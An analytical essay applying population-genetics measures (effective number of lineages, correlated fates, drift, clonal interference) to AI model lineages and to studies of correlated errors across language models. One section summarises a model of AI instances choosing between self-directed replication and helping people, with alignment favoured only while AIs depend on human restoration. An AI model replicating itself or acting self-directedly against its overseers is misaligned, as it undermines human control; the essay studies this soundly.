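Economists measure market concentration with the sum of squared shares, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). The effective number is one divided by the HHI. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an anonymous paper under review, applies the index to downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Repeat downloads of a model by the same user on the same day count once. The paper leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which reduces the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000 but keeps 97.6% of downloads.

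The figure of 851,000 does not fit well with data from July 2026, when only 14.4% of 2.96 million models, or about 426,000, had reached 200 downloads. A model's lifetime downloads cannot fall, so unless Hugging Face or its users deleted a great many models, the two analyses must count downloads differently.

The paper lists the ten developer accounts with the largest shares of downloads among models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The top two, lmstudio-community and deepseek-ai, had 16.4% and 9.6%, and the tenth had 2.2%. Accounts outside the top ten had the remaining 46.6%. The effective number of developers is therefore between about 18, if those other accounts were almost as large as the tenth, and about 22, if they were all tiny.

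For individual models, the same calculation gives a wider range, with an effective number of models between about 110 and 460. DeepSeek-R1 led with 2.8% of downloads, and the top ten together had only 13.2%.

Neither result is a count of lineages. The lmstudio-community account mainly repackages other developers' models, so much of its 16.4% should be credited to those developers if the trait of interest is in the base weights. The model list also includes both stable-diffusion-v1-5 and stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive, which seem to be the same model uploaded twice.

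For some analyses, the paper corrects for this by tracing each derivative through its recorded parents to a root model and crediting the download to the root's developer. It treats both ways of giving credit as valid. Credit should go to the root for a disposition in the base weights and to the derivative for a habit that fine-tuning added. Even when the root gets credit, the share of downloads held by developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half over the years charted.

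Downloads used to be far more concentrated. For 2021 the paper gives indices of around 0.3 and 0.6 for developers and nations. The 0.3 must be the developers' index, because grouping developers into nations can only raise the sum of squares, and it corresponds to an effective number of about 3.3 developers. Concentration then fell for several years and began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen gained share.

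These figures are a poor guide to the number of lineages at the frontier. A model downloaded once may serve millions of users or never be run. Most downloads are also of small models. In the Hugging Face figures from July 2026, models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date among models of known size, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. The figures omit closed models, which held the top four places in the September ranking, because nobody outside the companies can download them. Nobody can calculate an effective number for the whole market until those companies publish usage figures.

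## When copies succeed or fail together: correlated fates and effective size

The effective number of lineages assumes that all copies of a lineage succeed or fail together, while a count of running copies assumes that each does so independently. Most copies fall between these extremes. For example, when one customer cancels a contract, only that customer's copies disappear. The usual measure of how closely two copies' fates are tied is their correlation, ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the copies always succeed or fail together.

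### How many independent copies a lineage is worth

Let a copy's success be the number of copies that replace it in the next cycle. Suppose this number has variance σ² for each of a lineage's n copies, and any two copies have correlation ρ. The variance of their total success is the sum of n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average success:

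σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If the copies are independent, the variance is σ²/n, so good and bad luck nearly cancel out in a large lineage. If ρ is 1, the variance is σ² however many copies there are. For values in between, adding copies shrinks only the second term.

The effective sample size is the number of independent copies whose average success would be just as variable. Setting σ²/n* equal to the expression above gives

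n* = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which can never exceed 1/ρ. Take a lineage of 250,000 copies with a correlation of only 0.01. Its first hundred copies are worth about 50 independent ones, and the remaining 249,900 add only about 50 more.

Survey statisticians use this formula, which goes back to Leslie Kish, when they interview several people from the same household or village. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies it to teams of language-model agents to estimate how many independent answers a team effectively gives. But the correlation between answers need not equal the correlation between fates, since two copies can give different answers and still be shut down by the same power cut.

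The effective sample size measures how well luck averages out within one lineage, whereas the effective population size (Ne) measures how much chance moves the shares of types. If a chip shortage halves the number of copies in every lineage, fates within each lineage are closely tied, and the effective sample size may be near 1. But no type's share has changed, so the shortage has caused no drift.

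### From common shocks to drift

An elementary calculation connects the two measures. Let lineage i have a share w_i of all copies, and let its growth in each cycle differ from the average by a random amount ε_i. These shocks are independent between lineages and have mean zero and variance v. If a trait has a total share x, small shocks change that share by about

Δx = (1 − x) Σ w_i ε_i (lineages with the trait) − x Σ w_i ε_i (lineages without it).

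The variance of this change is

v[(1 − x)² Σ w_i² (with) + x² Σ w_i² (without)].

Now suppose that many lineages have the trait, many lack it, and size has nothing to do with which ones have it. The lineages with the trait then account for about a fraction x of the sum of all squared shares, Σw², and the variance simplifies to v·x(1 − x)·Σw². In a Wright–Fisher population it would be x(1 − x)/Ne, so

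Ne = 1/(v Σw²).

Ne is the effective number of lineages divided by v. The invented market has an effective number of 3.9. If each lineage either doubled or vanished on a coin toss every cycle, v would be 1 and Ne would also be 3.9. If a lineage's growth is typically 30% above or below average, v is 0.09 and Ne is about 43. An 8% chance per cycle that the developer withdraws the whole lineage would give nearly the same v. The calculation assumes small shocks, so it is only a rough guide when v is 1. It also assumes many lineages, and this market has only eight.

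The variance v is the variance of a lineage's average success, so the formula for correlated copies can replace it. With N copies in total and the same σ² and ρ in every lineage, the result is

1/Ne = σ²[ρ Σw² + (1 − ρ)/N].

The table applies this to a million copies in the same market, with σ² = 1, which is about the Wright–Fisher value.

| Correlation between copies of a lineage, ρ | Ne |
|---|---|
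| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 38,000 |
| 0.01 | 390 |
| 0.09 | 43 |
| 1 | 3.9 |

A million is therefore the right N only if the copies' fates are almost perfectly independent. A correlation of one in ten thousand, too weak to notice in a small sample, reduces Ne by 96%. Once ρ is well above 1/N, the number of copies has little effect on Ne. With ρ = 0.01, for example, Ne is 390 for both one million and ten million copies.

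This formula should include only the part of the correlation that is not shared across lineages. Lineages that rent the same data centres or sell to the same customers will often rise and fall together, and using the full correlation as ρ would then overstate the drift.

### When each type sits in a single lineage

The formula for Ne does not hold if only one lineage has the trait. With two lineages, the variance of the change in the trait's share is then 2v·x²(1 − x)². The variance from ordinary drift is proportional to x(1 − x), so no single Ne can match the two at every share. For v = 0.09, the matching Ne is 22 if the trait has half of the market, 62 if it has a tenth, and about 560 if it has a hundredth. The same problem occurs in the invented market of eight lineages, where, at the same v, Ne is about 37 for a trait that only the largest lineage has and about 890 for a trait that only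 the smallest has.

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, found a squared term of this kind when he let a gene's advantage vary at random from one generation to the next. A large population does not remove this randomness. In one of his examples, a gene starts with a share of 1%, and its average advantage is a tenth of the variance in that advantage. Its chance of taking over is only about 3%, even in a population so large that ordinary drift is negligible.

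Bacteria provide experimental evidence. In *Asynchronous abundance fluctuations can drive giant genotype frequency fluctuations*, Ascensao, Lok and Hallatschek (2024) mixed two closely related strains of *E. coli* in proportions that varied about a hundredfold. They let each mixture grow for a day, divided it into sixteen cultures, and grew these for another day under the same conditions. They then measured how much the rarer strain's share varied among the sixteen cultures. Ordinary drift would have made the variance proportional to the share, but it was roughly proportional to the square of the share.

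The two strains' numbers mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation above 90%, but the small remaining difference produced fluctuations far larger than drift. A different pair of strains showed only ordinary drift, so related types do not always behave this way. Ascensao and colleagues also reanalysed a yeast experiment and found both patterns. The variance was roughly proportional to a variant's share when the variant was rare, and to the square of its share when it was common.

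They explain these results with a formula that has one term for each pattern:

Var(Δx) = x(1 − x)/Ne + δ x²(1 − x)².

The first term is ordinary drift from the independent luck of individuals. In the second, δ depends on how much more strongly offspring numbers vary together within a type than between types. If all offspring numbers are equally correlated, δ is zero. Suppose two AI lineages have half a million copies each, σ² is 1, and ρ is 0.01 within lineages and 0 between them. The first term alone would typically move the shares by 0.05 percentage points per cycle, and the second by 3.5 points.

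The earlier rule of thumb, that selection outweighs chance when an advantage is well above 1/Ne, is badly wrong here. For a rare newcomer, Ascensao and colleagues put the threshold at about (δ/2)·ln(δNe). With the numbers above, δ is 0.02 and Ne in the first term is about a million, so the threshold is an advantage of about 10%, instead of one in a million. A new variant with a 3% advantage would therefore fare little better than one with no advantage, despite the million copies.

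These experiments confirm that very large populations can fluctuate as the arithmetic of correlated offspring predicts. That arithmetic is not specific to bacteria, but the experiments cannot show how strongly the fates of AI models are correlated.

### Shared risk also lowers growth

Correlated fates also change which types selection favours, an effect separate from drift. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, explains this through the difference between a type's number of offspring and its share of the population. Suppose a lineage has 80% of a market and the other lineages stay the same size. If it grows by 50%, its share rises to 86%, but if it shrinks by 50%, its share falls to 67%. It therefore loses more share in a bad cycle than it gains in an equally good one. A lineage with 1% of the market gains or loses almost exactly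 half a percentage point, so the same fluctuations barely reduce its average share.

This gives rare types an edge. Kimura's formula doesn't include this edge, so a type with no advantage on average takes over with a probability equal to its starting share. In the model of Ascensao and colleagues, which does include it, a rare type takes over with a probability higher than its starting share.

Biologists studied the main kinds of variability separately at first. In a 1974 model by John Gillespie, every individual's luck is independent, and variability reduces a type's fitness by σ²/N, which is negligible in a large population. Frank and Slatkin (1990), in *Evolution in a variable environment*, brought the cases together by splitting the variance of a type's success into the variance of individuals and the correlation between them. For two types with equal shares and average success near 1,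 selection favours the type with the larger value of

μ − ρσ²/2,

where μ is average success. In this formula Frank defines ρ over pairs drawn at random, which may contain the same individual twice, so his ρ equals the whole bracket ρ + (1 − ρ)/n in the variance formula above. Gillespie's model is then the special case in which a pair is correlated only if it happens to be the same individual twice.

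Suppose lineage A has an average success of 1.00 and lineage B only 0.98, with σ² = 0.1 for both. All of A's copies run in one data centre, so ρ is 1, while B's owners run their copies separately and ρ is 0.1. A's value is 0.95 and B's is 0.975, so selection favours B despite its lower average. If A had only a tenth of the market, it would tend to gain share because it is rare. Frank says that in the long run the type favoured at equal shares is still more likely to take over.

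Economists have used the same distinction to explain attitudes to risk. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) credits its simplest form to Lewontin and Cohen, who showed in 1969 that a population's long-run growth follows the arithmetic mean if each individual bears its own risk and the geometric mean if all bear the same risk. Suppose each copy leaves either three copies or one, with equal odds. If the copies' outcomes are independent, a large population doubles every cycle and is 1,024 times as large after ten cycles. If all copies have the same outcome in each cycle, five good cycles and five bad ones make the population only 243 times as large.

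Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, concluded that evolution should make individuals less averse to risks of their own than to risks they share with everyone. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) adds the case in which offspring tend to inherit their parents' luck, and finds that the population then grows even faster. In the extreme case, half of the copies would found lines that triple every cycle and half lines that never grow, and the population would be about 29,500 times as large after ten cycles. Derivatives of a popular model may inherit its luck this way if they keep its users.

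### Alignment as insurance against a shared failure

If a whole type bears the same risk, it can protect itself by having its members do different things. In the simple model of Brennan and Lo (2012), *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, each individual chooses between two actions. Lo and Zhao build on this model, with AI instances that choose between replicating and helping people. Helping uses up a fraction c of an instance's resources. Lo and Zhao call the helpful action aligned, whatever the system's internal aims. An AI type inherits f, the probability that an instance takes the aligned action.

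In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance leaves m offspring and an aligned one m(1 − c), so helping is costly. With probability p, however, a cycle brings a shock that strikes all instances, such as a hardware failure or a coordinated shutdown. Each instance then leaves only the h_A offspring that its lineage can restore without human help, plus another h_H if humans restore it. In the simplest version, humans give no rewards in normal cycles, and after a shock they restore every aligned instance and no self-directed ones. The long-run growth rate of a lineage is then

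p·log(h_A + f·h_H) + (1 − p)·log(m(1 − f·c)).

If AI systems cannot restore themselves at all, h_A is 0. Raising f slightly then improves the first term at a rate of p/f and worsens the second at a rate of (1 − p)c/(1 − fc). The two balance at

f = p/c,

or at f = 1 if p is larger than c. With a 5% chance of a shock per cycle and a cost of 10%, selection favours lineages in which half of the instances help people. Lo and Zhao simulated six types with these values, ranging from fully self-directed to fully aligned. The fully self-directed type disappeared at the first shock, and over time the type with f = 0.5 became the most common.

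The result depends on humans knowing which instances to restore. With the same p and c, selection favours no alignment if humans treat instances correctly less than about 74% of the time, because self-directed instances then get too much of the help without giving anything up for it. The result also depends on AI systems needing humans. As the AI systems' restoration capacity grows, the favoured share falls by 0.95 times the ratio h_A/h_H and reaches zero at a ratio of p/((1 − p)c), or about 0.53.

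So far, instances have shared the same risks but chosen their actions independently. If all instances of a lineage make the same choice, as in the appendix mentioned earlier, the lineage's best policy is either always to help or never to help, unless the two are equally good. With perfect targeting and the same p and c, always helping is best only if the ratio of autonomous to human restoration is at most about 0.16.

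| Ratio h_A/h_H | Favoured aligned share, independent choices | Favoured aligned share, all copies act as one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 40.5% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% |

Coordination lowers the threshold from 0.53 to 0.16, and in that sense it makes alignment harder to sustain, as Lo and Zhao conclude. But below 0.16, the coordinated lineage is more aligned than the independent one. Coordination makes the outcome more extreme, and it threatens people mainly once AI systems can do a fair part of their own restoration.

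Lo and Zhao do not work out what happens between full independence and full coordination. A simple calculation suggests that a lineage needs few independent choices to protect itself from shocks. Suppose its copies form ten equal groups, and each group acts as one and independently chooses alignment half the time. The chance that all ten are self-directed when a shock comes is 1 in 1,024. With a shock every twenty cycles on average, that would happen about once in 20,000 cycles. If all the copies acted as one with the same odds, it would happen about once in 40 cycles.

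The model contains no drift, because Lo and Zhao treat each lineage as infinitely large and apply shocks to every lineage at once. Two lineages with the same f therefore keep the same relative sizes forever. In a real market, a flaw in one lineage's weights would not affect its competitors, and with only a few lineages, the most aligned one could easily disappear.

Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out coordinated behaviour, risks that differ in kind, and the companies that decide which systems to build and deploy. They call their thresholds theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, and they know of no record of past failures from which to estimate p. The ratio p/c also depends on the length of a cycle. They drew 400,000 sets of values from ranges they considered illustrative, with no autonomous restoration and no rewards, and selection favoured some alignment in only 7.9%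 of them. They warn against reading such figures as probabilities.

Selection in the model can also be very slow. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which human control had aligned most of the population and then ended. The average aligned share took a median of between 600 and 2,200 cycles to come close to its long-run value. Even at three months per cycle, 600 cycles would take 150 years.

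## How similar the answers of real models are

Effective population size depends heavily on the correlation ρ between copies' fates, and the examples so far have used invented values for ρ. Researchers have measured a related quantity, how often copies and models make the same mistakes. They usually give two models the same questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and calculate the correlation between the two lists of marks. The formula for effective sample size then converts this correlation into a number of independent answers.

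### Copies of one model

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, set up a prediction market, where traders bet on answers and the price reflects their combined opinion. The ten traders were copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. Each question came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the traders chose between a true and a false answer.

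The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time. Adding copies did not help, as the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 and accuracy between 66% and 70% with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies. The traders could see the market price before they bet, which might have led them to imitate each other, but Llama copies that answered separately still had a correlation of 0.59.

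Other tasks give similar or higher values. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models for rough numerical estimates on 529 questions. The errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty copies are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty estimates typically reduced the error by 1.7%, whereas unbiased and independent estimates would have reduced it by at least 74%. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had each of seven open-weight models judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On their main set of questions, the ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

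Copies of one model can have correlated errors without influencing each other. Suppose that a model gets question j wrong with probability q_j, and that every copy answers independently. Across the whole set of questions, the correlation between two copies is then

ρ = Var(q_j) / (q̄(1 − q̄)),

where q̄ is the average of the q_j. If the model always misses 40% of the questions and never misses the rest, ρ is 1. If it misses half of the questions with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.1, it still gets 40% wrong on average, but ρ is only 0.375. Fortuna and Bertalanič's data fit this picture. When they subtracted a model's average error on each question in each run of the experiment, the correlation between its copies practically vanished, to between −0.01 and 0.03. Subtracting a single average for all runs left a correlation of up to 0.65, because some models received differently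 worded prompts in different runs.

For copies of one model, the error correlation mostly measures how consistently the model answers. This explains the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. In Begin and colleagues' experiments, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and barely changed accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation was 0.21, but accuracy had fallen from 71% to 62%.

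Training also affects how similar the answers are. Many developers finish a model with preference training, which teaches it to favour the kinds of answers that evaluators preferred. Begin and colleagues compared the open model Tulu 3 before and after this step. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. In another pair of models it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier model was right only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing, and guesses are uncorrelated.

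Begin and colleagues conclude that preference training is the main cause of the similarity, because it concentrates a model's answers on the preferred one. This pushes each q_j in the formula towards 0 or 1. The larger Tulu model also became more accurate, from 68% to 78%, so some of the extra agreement was on right answers. The evidence comes from one test and one method of preference training, and repeating the comparison on closed models would require access to their intermediate versions.

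### Models from different developers

Begin and colleagues also compared Llama with similar-sized models from the Qwen, Mistral and GLM families. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten models are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

Larger models do not seem much more independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The mean correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, against about 94% predicted for independent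 judges with the same individual error rates. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with less than one expected if they were independent.

By the same measure, ten human labels for each pair were worth 5.79 independent votes. This comparison is biased in people's favor because the human majority defines the right answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct and can't appear as a shared error. Careless mistakes also make human labels look more independent without making them more useful.

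Enlarging the panel hardly changes the result. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same kind of task and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. The effective size was 2.3 to 3.8 when they measured how well the panel reproduced the whole spread of human opinion, and 4.2 to 6.5 when they measured how varied the errors were. A panel's effective size therefore depends on what the independent answers are for.

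The effect of sharing a developer is less clear. In Kohli's panel, models from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, while other pairs averaged 0.39, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, found a larger gap, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

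Several of these models were old by late 2026. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The mean correlation between models was 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests, which makes the fifteen equivalent to about 2.0 independent models, and 0.38 on a harder test, which makes them equivalent to about 2.4. Repeated answers from the best single model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for answers from six models of similar accuracy.

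Two newer models look even more alike. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test on financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each misclassified 35 of 483 passages, and 27 of those were the same passages. If their errors were independent, they would have shared two or three. The correlation between their errors is about 0.75. For 25 of the 27 shared passages, at least one of the other 42 models gave the correct classification, so impossible questions don't explain most of the shared errors, although ambiguous passages could explain some of them.

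At least one study is an exception. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated from what 62 tasks required. Eight weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between the two best, Claude and Gemini, was only 0.12. With 62 tasks the uncertainty is wide, roughly from −0.13 to 0.36, and the study measured the size of deviations instead of counting wrong answers. Still, 0.12 is well below the values in the other studies.

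### The dispute over the baseline

A high correlation between models' errors can result from the way error is measured. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, whereas earlier research put human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro defined the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, only because they faced the same outcomes.

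Differences in question difficulty have a similar effect. Suppose two models each miss 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Each model is wrong 30% of the time, so someone who knows only this would expect both to be wrong on 9% of the questions. But both are wrong on 13%, even if they answer each question independently.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters. They took 72 models' answers to about 14,000 exam questions, and 451 mostly open models' answers to about 12,000 harder ones. Earlier researchers had compared agreement on such data with what the models' accuracy alone would predict. Jo and colleagues instead used a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

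Φ(a_i·θ_j + d_i).

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the question is, a_i is how much ability matters for it, and Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability. They estimated these values from the answers, subtracted the predicted results from the actual ones, and looked for correlation in what was left. Most models seemed strongly correlated when they ignored differences in difficulty, but accounting for those differences removed most of the correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

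In their second experiment, however, Jo and colleagues applied the same method to OpenAI's models alone, which probably share much of their design and training data, and found almost no excess correlation. As they added models from other developers, correlation among the OpenAI models appeared. This is because when all the models in a data set are similar, the method rates the questions they all miss as very hard and those they all get right as very easy. Difficulty then accounts for all their agreement, leaving none to count as excess correlation. The same happened with 40 random forests, a simple kind of prediction program, which seemed unrelated until other kinds of program were added.

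More data of the same kind can't settle the question. Jo and colleagues prove that any pattern of right and wrong answers is consistent with independent models if the probabilities for each question can be chosen freely, so an analyst has to decide what counts as difficulty. For the 72 models, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether real similarity was absent or hidden. For the 451 models, they concluded that some of the similarity was real, because the models fell into two clusters that matched their makers more closely than the subjects they were good at.

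Despite these experiments, the effective numbers still describe the effect of averaging on a particular test. If all ten copies miss a question, asking all ten doesn't help, whatever the reason they miss it. But the numbers don't apply to other tests, since a test whose questions were all equally hard would give lower correlations. They are also little evidence of why the answers are correlated, because for copies of one model with the same prompt, almost all of the correlation disappears once each question has its own q_j.

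Much of the disagreement is about whether to measure difficulty by people's answers or by the models' answers. Kohli's prediction of 94% already allowed for difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each pair. This adjustment explained only 7% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy, or 13.5% with a finer scale. Jo and colleagues infer difficulty from the models' own answers. A question that people find easy but nearly all models get wrong therefore counts as a shared error under Kohli's measure and as a hard question under theirs. Kohli's measure is more useful to someone worried about flaws that many models share, because it does not attribute those flaws to the difficulty of the questions.

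Question difficulty also doesn't easily explain why some pairs of models share more errors than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently pairs of 38 models wrote by how poorly a compression program could shorten each pair's texts together. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that wrote more differently chose the same wrong answer less often, even after adjustment for accuracy, the meaning of their texts and how tempting each question's wrong answers were. The association was modest (average partial correlation −0.22).

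### From shared errors to shared fates

Drift depends only on the part of the correlation that lineages do not share. For errors, a rough counterpart is the correlation within models minus the correlation between them. This difference should be less sensitive to the choice of baseline, since questions that are hard for every model raise both correlations.

| Measurement | Copies of one model | Different models | Difference |
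|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Chen | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

In the earlier formula for Ne, ρ is the correlation between copies' fates. The experiments measured correlation across questions at a single time, and none of them recorded which models people went on using, so these differences should not be used as ρ. Using them anyway would give an Ne of between 10 and 14 for the invented market of eight lineages and a million copies.

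The earlier examples of the power cut and the separately owned copies suggest that the two correlations can differ in either direction. Most mistakes don't affect which model people use, but a shared error leads to a shared fate when it is serious enough to make a developer withdraw the model or many customers stop using it.

Such events are rare, and average correlations predict rare events badly. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. Estimating ρ for fates would require records of how many copies of each lineage ran in each cycle and why the numbers changed. Even with complete records, the estimate would be rough because most lineages have been through only a few cycles.

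## Inheritance from a single parent, and what merging and distillation change

Developers who fine-tune an earlier model start from all of its weights, so the new model inherits its parent's coding skill, habit of flattering users and blind spots together. Biologists call reproduction from a single parent asexual. In sexual species, recombination shuffles the genes of two parents, so offspring can inherit a useful gene without the harmful ones that accompanied it in the parent. Without recombination, whether a trait spreads or dies out depends on the other traits inherited with it.

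Suppose only one of four base models reliably admits when it doesn't know an answer. Customers like this habit, which alone would raise the model's copying rate by 3%. But the model is expensive to run, which lowers the rate by 10%. Selection acts on the net disadvantage of about 7%. If the developer retires the model because of its cost, the useful habit is lost too, unless somebody later revives the stored weights.

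### Background selection

Harmful mutations are much more common than beneficial ones. Suppose each new individual picks up U new harmful mutations on average, and each mutation lowers fitness by a fraction s. Selection removes carriers while mutation produces new ones, and a large population settles into a balance where the share of individuals without harmful mutations stays constant. Their offspring have no new harmful mutations with probability e^(−U), so their share stays constant only if the population's average fitness is e^(−U) times theirs. If the number of harmful mutations per individual follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, this relative average fitness is e^(−λs). Therefore λ = U/s, and a fraction e^(−U/s) of the population has no harmful mutations.

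Everyone else leaves descendants only for a while. In the long run the whole population descends from the mutation-free group, so drift acts as if the other individuals were not there. Neher (2013), in *Genetic draft, selective interference, and population genetics of rapid adaptation*, gives the size of this group, which is also the effective size:

Ne = N·e^(−U/s).

With N = 10^6, U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, the average individual has five harmful mutations, 0.7% of individuals have none, and Ne is about 6,700. Milder mutations reduce Ne more, because selection takes longer to remove them, so more individuals carry them at any one time. With s = 0.01 the formula gives 45, but it is no longer reliable, because chance would soon eliminate such a small group with such a slight advantage. An asexual population can almost never rebuild the mutation-free type once it is lost, and biologists call this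 one-way loss Muller's ratchet.

Biologists use this correction for real asexual species. *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet*, a study of a fish called the Amazon molly, includes in Ne only the individuals free of strongly harmful mutations. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* adds evidence from genomes. It compared diversity at sites where a mutation changes a protein with diversity at sites where it doesn't. The ratio of the first to the second was significantly higher in asexual species than in sexual ones, which suggests that selection removes slightly harmful mutations less effectively in them.

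Something similar could happen among derivatives. Fine-tuning a model for one task can damage its other abilities, which gives developers less reason to build on it. If most derivatives have such damage, future models will descend from the undamaged minority, and a useful trait that first appears in a damaged derivative will probably die out with it. It is too early to put AI numbers into the formula, though, because the balance takes roughly 1/s generations to develop. In the example that is 50 generations, or more than twelve years at three months per cycle. The formula also assumes that a line never loses its harmful mutations, whereas developers can repair a flaw on purpose.

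### Clonal interference

Beneficial mutations also compete with each other in an asexual population, which is called clonal interference. If two arise in different individuals, no descendant can inherit both, so one line must eventually displace the other. Neher describes Gerrish and Lenski's 1998 theory, in which a beneficial mutation takes over only if it becomes common before a better one appears. A larger population produces more beneficial mutations but also loses more of them to this competition.

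Desai and Fisher, in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, worked out how fast such a population adapts. In their basic model every beneficial mutation raises the growth rate by the same amount s, and each individual acquires one with probability U_b per generation. A new mutation survives its first risky generations with probability of about s. A small population therefore gains a lasting improvement about N·U_b·s times per generation, and each one has time to take over before the next arrives. The average growth rate then rises per generation by

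v = N·U_b·s²,

so a population twice as large adapts twice as fast.

In a large population, the next improvement arrives before the last one has taken over. Progress then depends on the small group at the front, whose members have q more improvements than the average individual. We can find q by calculating v for both the bulk of the population and the front.

The front group starts with a growth advantage of qs, which shrinks to zero as it becomes the majority, so its advantage averages qs/2. It needs about 2·ln(Nqs)/(qs) generations to become the majority, and in that time the population's average growth rate rises by qs. Hence v ≈ (qs)²/(2·ln(Nqs)). Meanwhile, the front group produces its own next successful mutant after about ln(s/U_b)/(qs) generations, which moves the front ahead by s. Hence v is also about qs²/ln(s/U_b). In a steady state the front and the bulk advance at the same speed,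 and setting the two expressions equal gives approximately

v = 2s²·ln(Ns) / (ln(s/U_b))².

Population size now appears only inside a logarithm. The table uses the estimates Neher reports for *E. coli*, about 10^−5 for U_b and 1% for s.

| Population size N | Rise in growth rate per 1,000 generations if improvements never interfered | Rise with interference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
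| 1,000,000 | 100% | 3.9% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 100,000% | 6.8% |

Increasing a population from a million to a billion individuals makes adaptation only about 1.75 times as fast. Nearly all the additional improvements arise in individuals already too far behind the front, and Desai and Fisher describe these improvements as wasted. An infinite-population calculation wrongly predicts ever faster adaptation, because it lets a tiny fraction of one individual with many improvements grow until it dominates.

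Experiments with microbes agree with the main prediction. In the virus experiments that Neher reviews, larger populations adapted only slightly faster. Researchers who put fluorescent markers into *E. coli* watched the clones compete. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, researchers can now sequence whole populations at intervals and follow individual mutations, some of which spread at first and then go extinct when a rival line wins. In *Application of simultaneous selective pressures slows adaptation*, populations under several selective pressures at once adapted more slowly overall. Interference would explain this, but so might trade-offs between the required adaptations.

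Developers also select for many traits at once, and competing improvements often arise in separate lineages. Suppose one laboratory makes its model much less likely to deceive users, and another makes its model much better at coding. If customers care more about coding, the second lineage displaces the first, even if everybody would have preferred a model with both improvements.

For AI, the N in these formulas is the number of new models developers train, not the number of running copies, because copies produce no new variants of their weights. The logarithm also depends on mutations being random, whereas engineers aim for particular improvements and can try to add a rival's better idea to their own model if they see it.

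### Genetic draft

When a beneficial mutation takes over an asexual population, everything else in the genome of its first carrier takes over with it. Biologists call this a selective sweep. *The neutral theory in an infinite population* (Gillespie, 2000) showed that sweeps cause random, drift-like changes in the shares of neutral traits even when the population is infinite, and named this force genetic draft.

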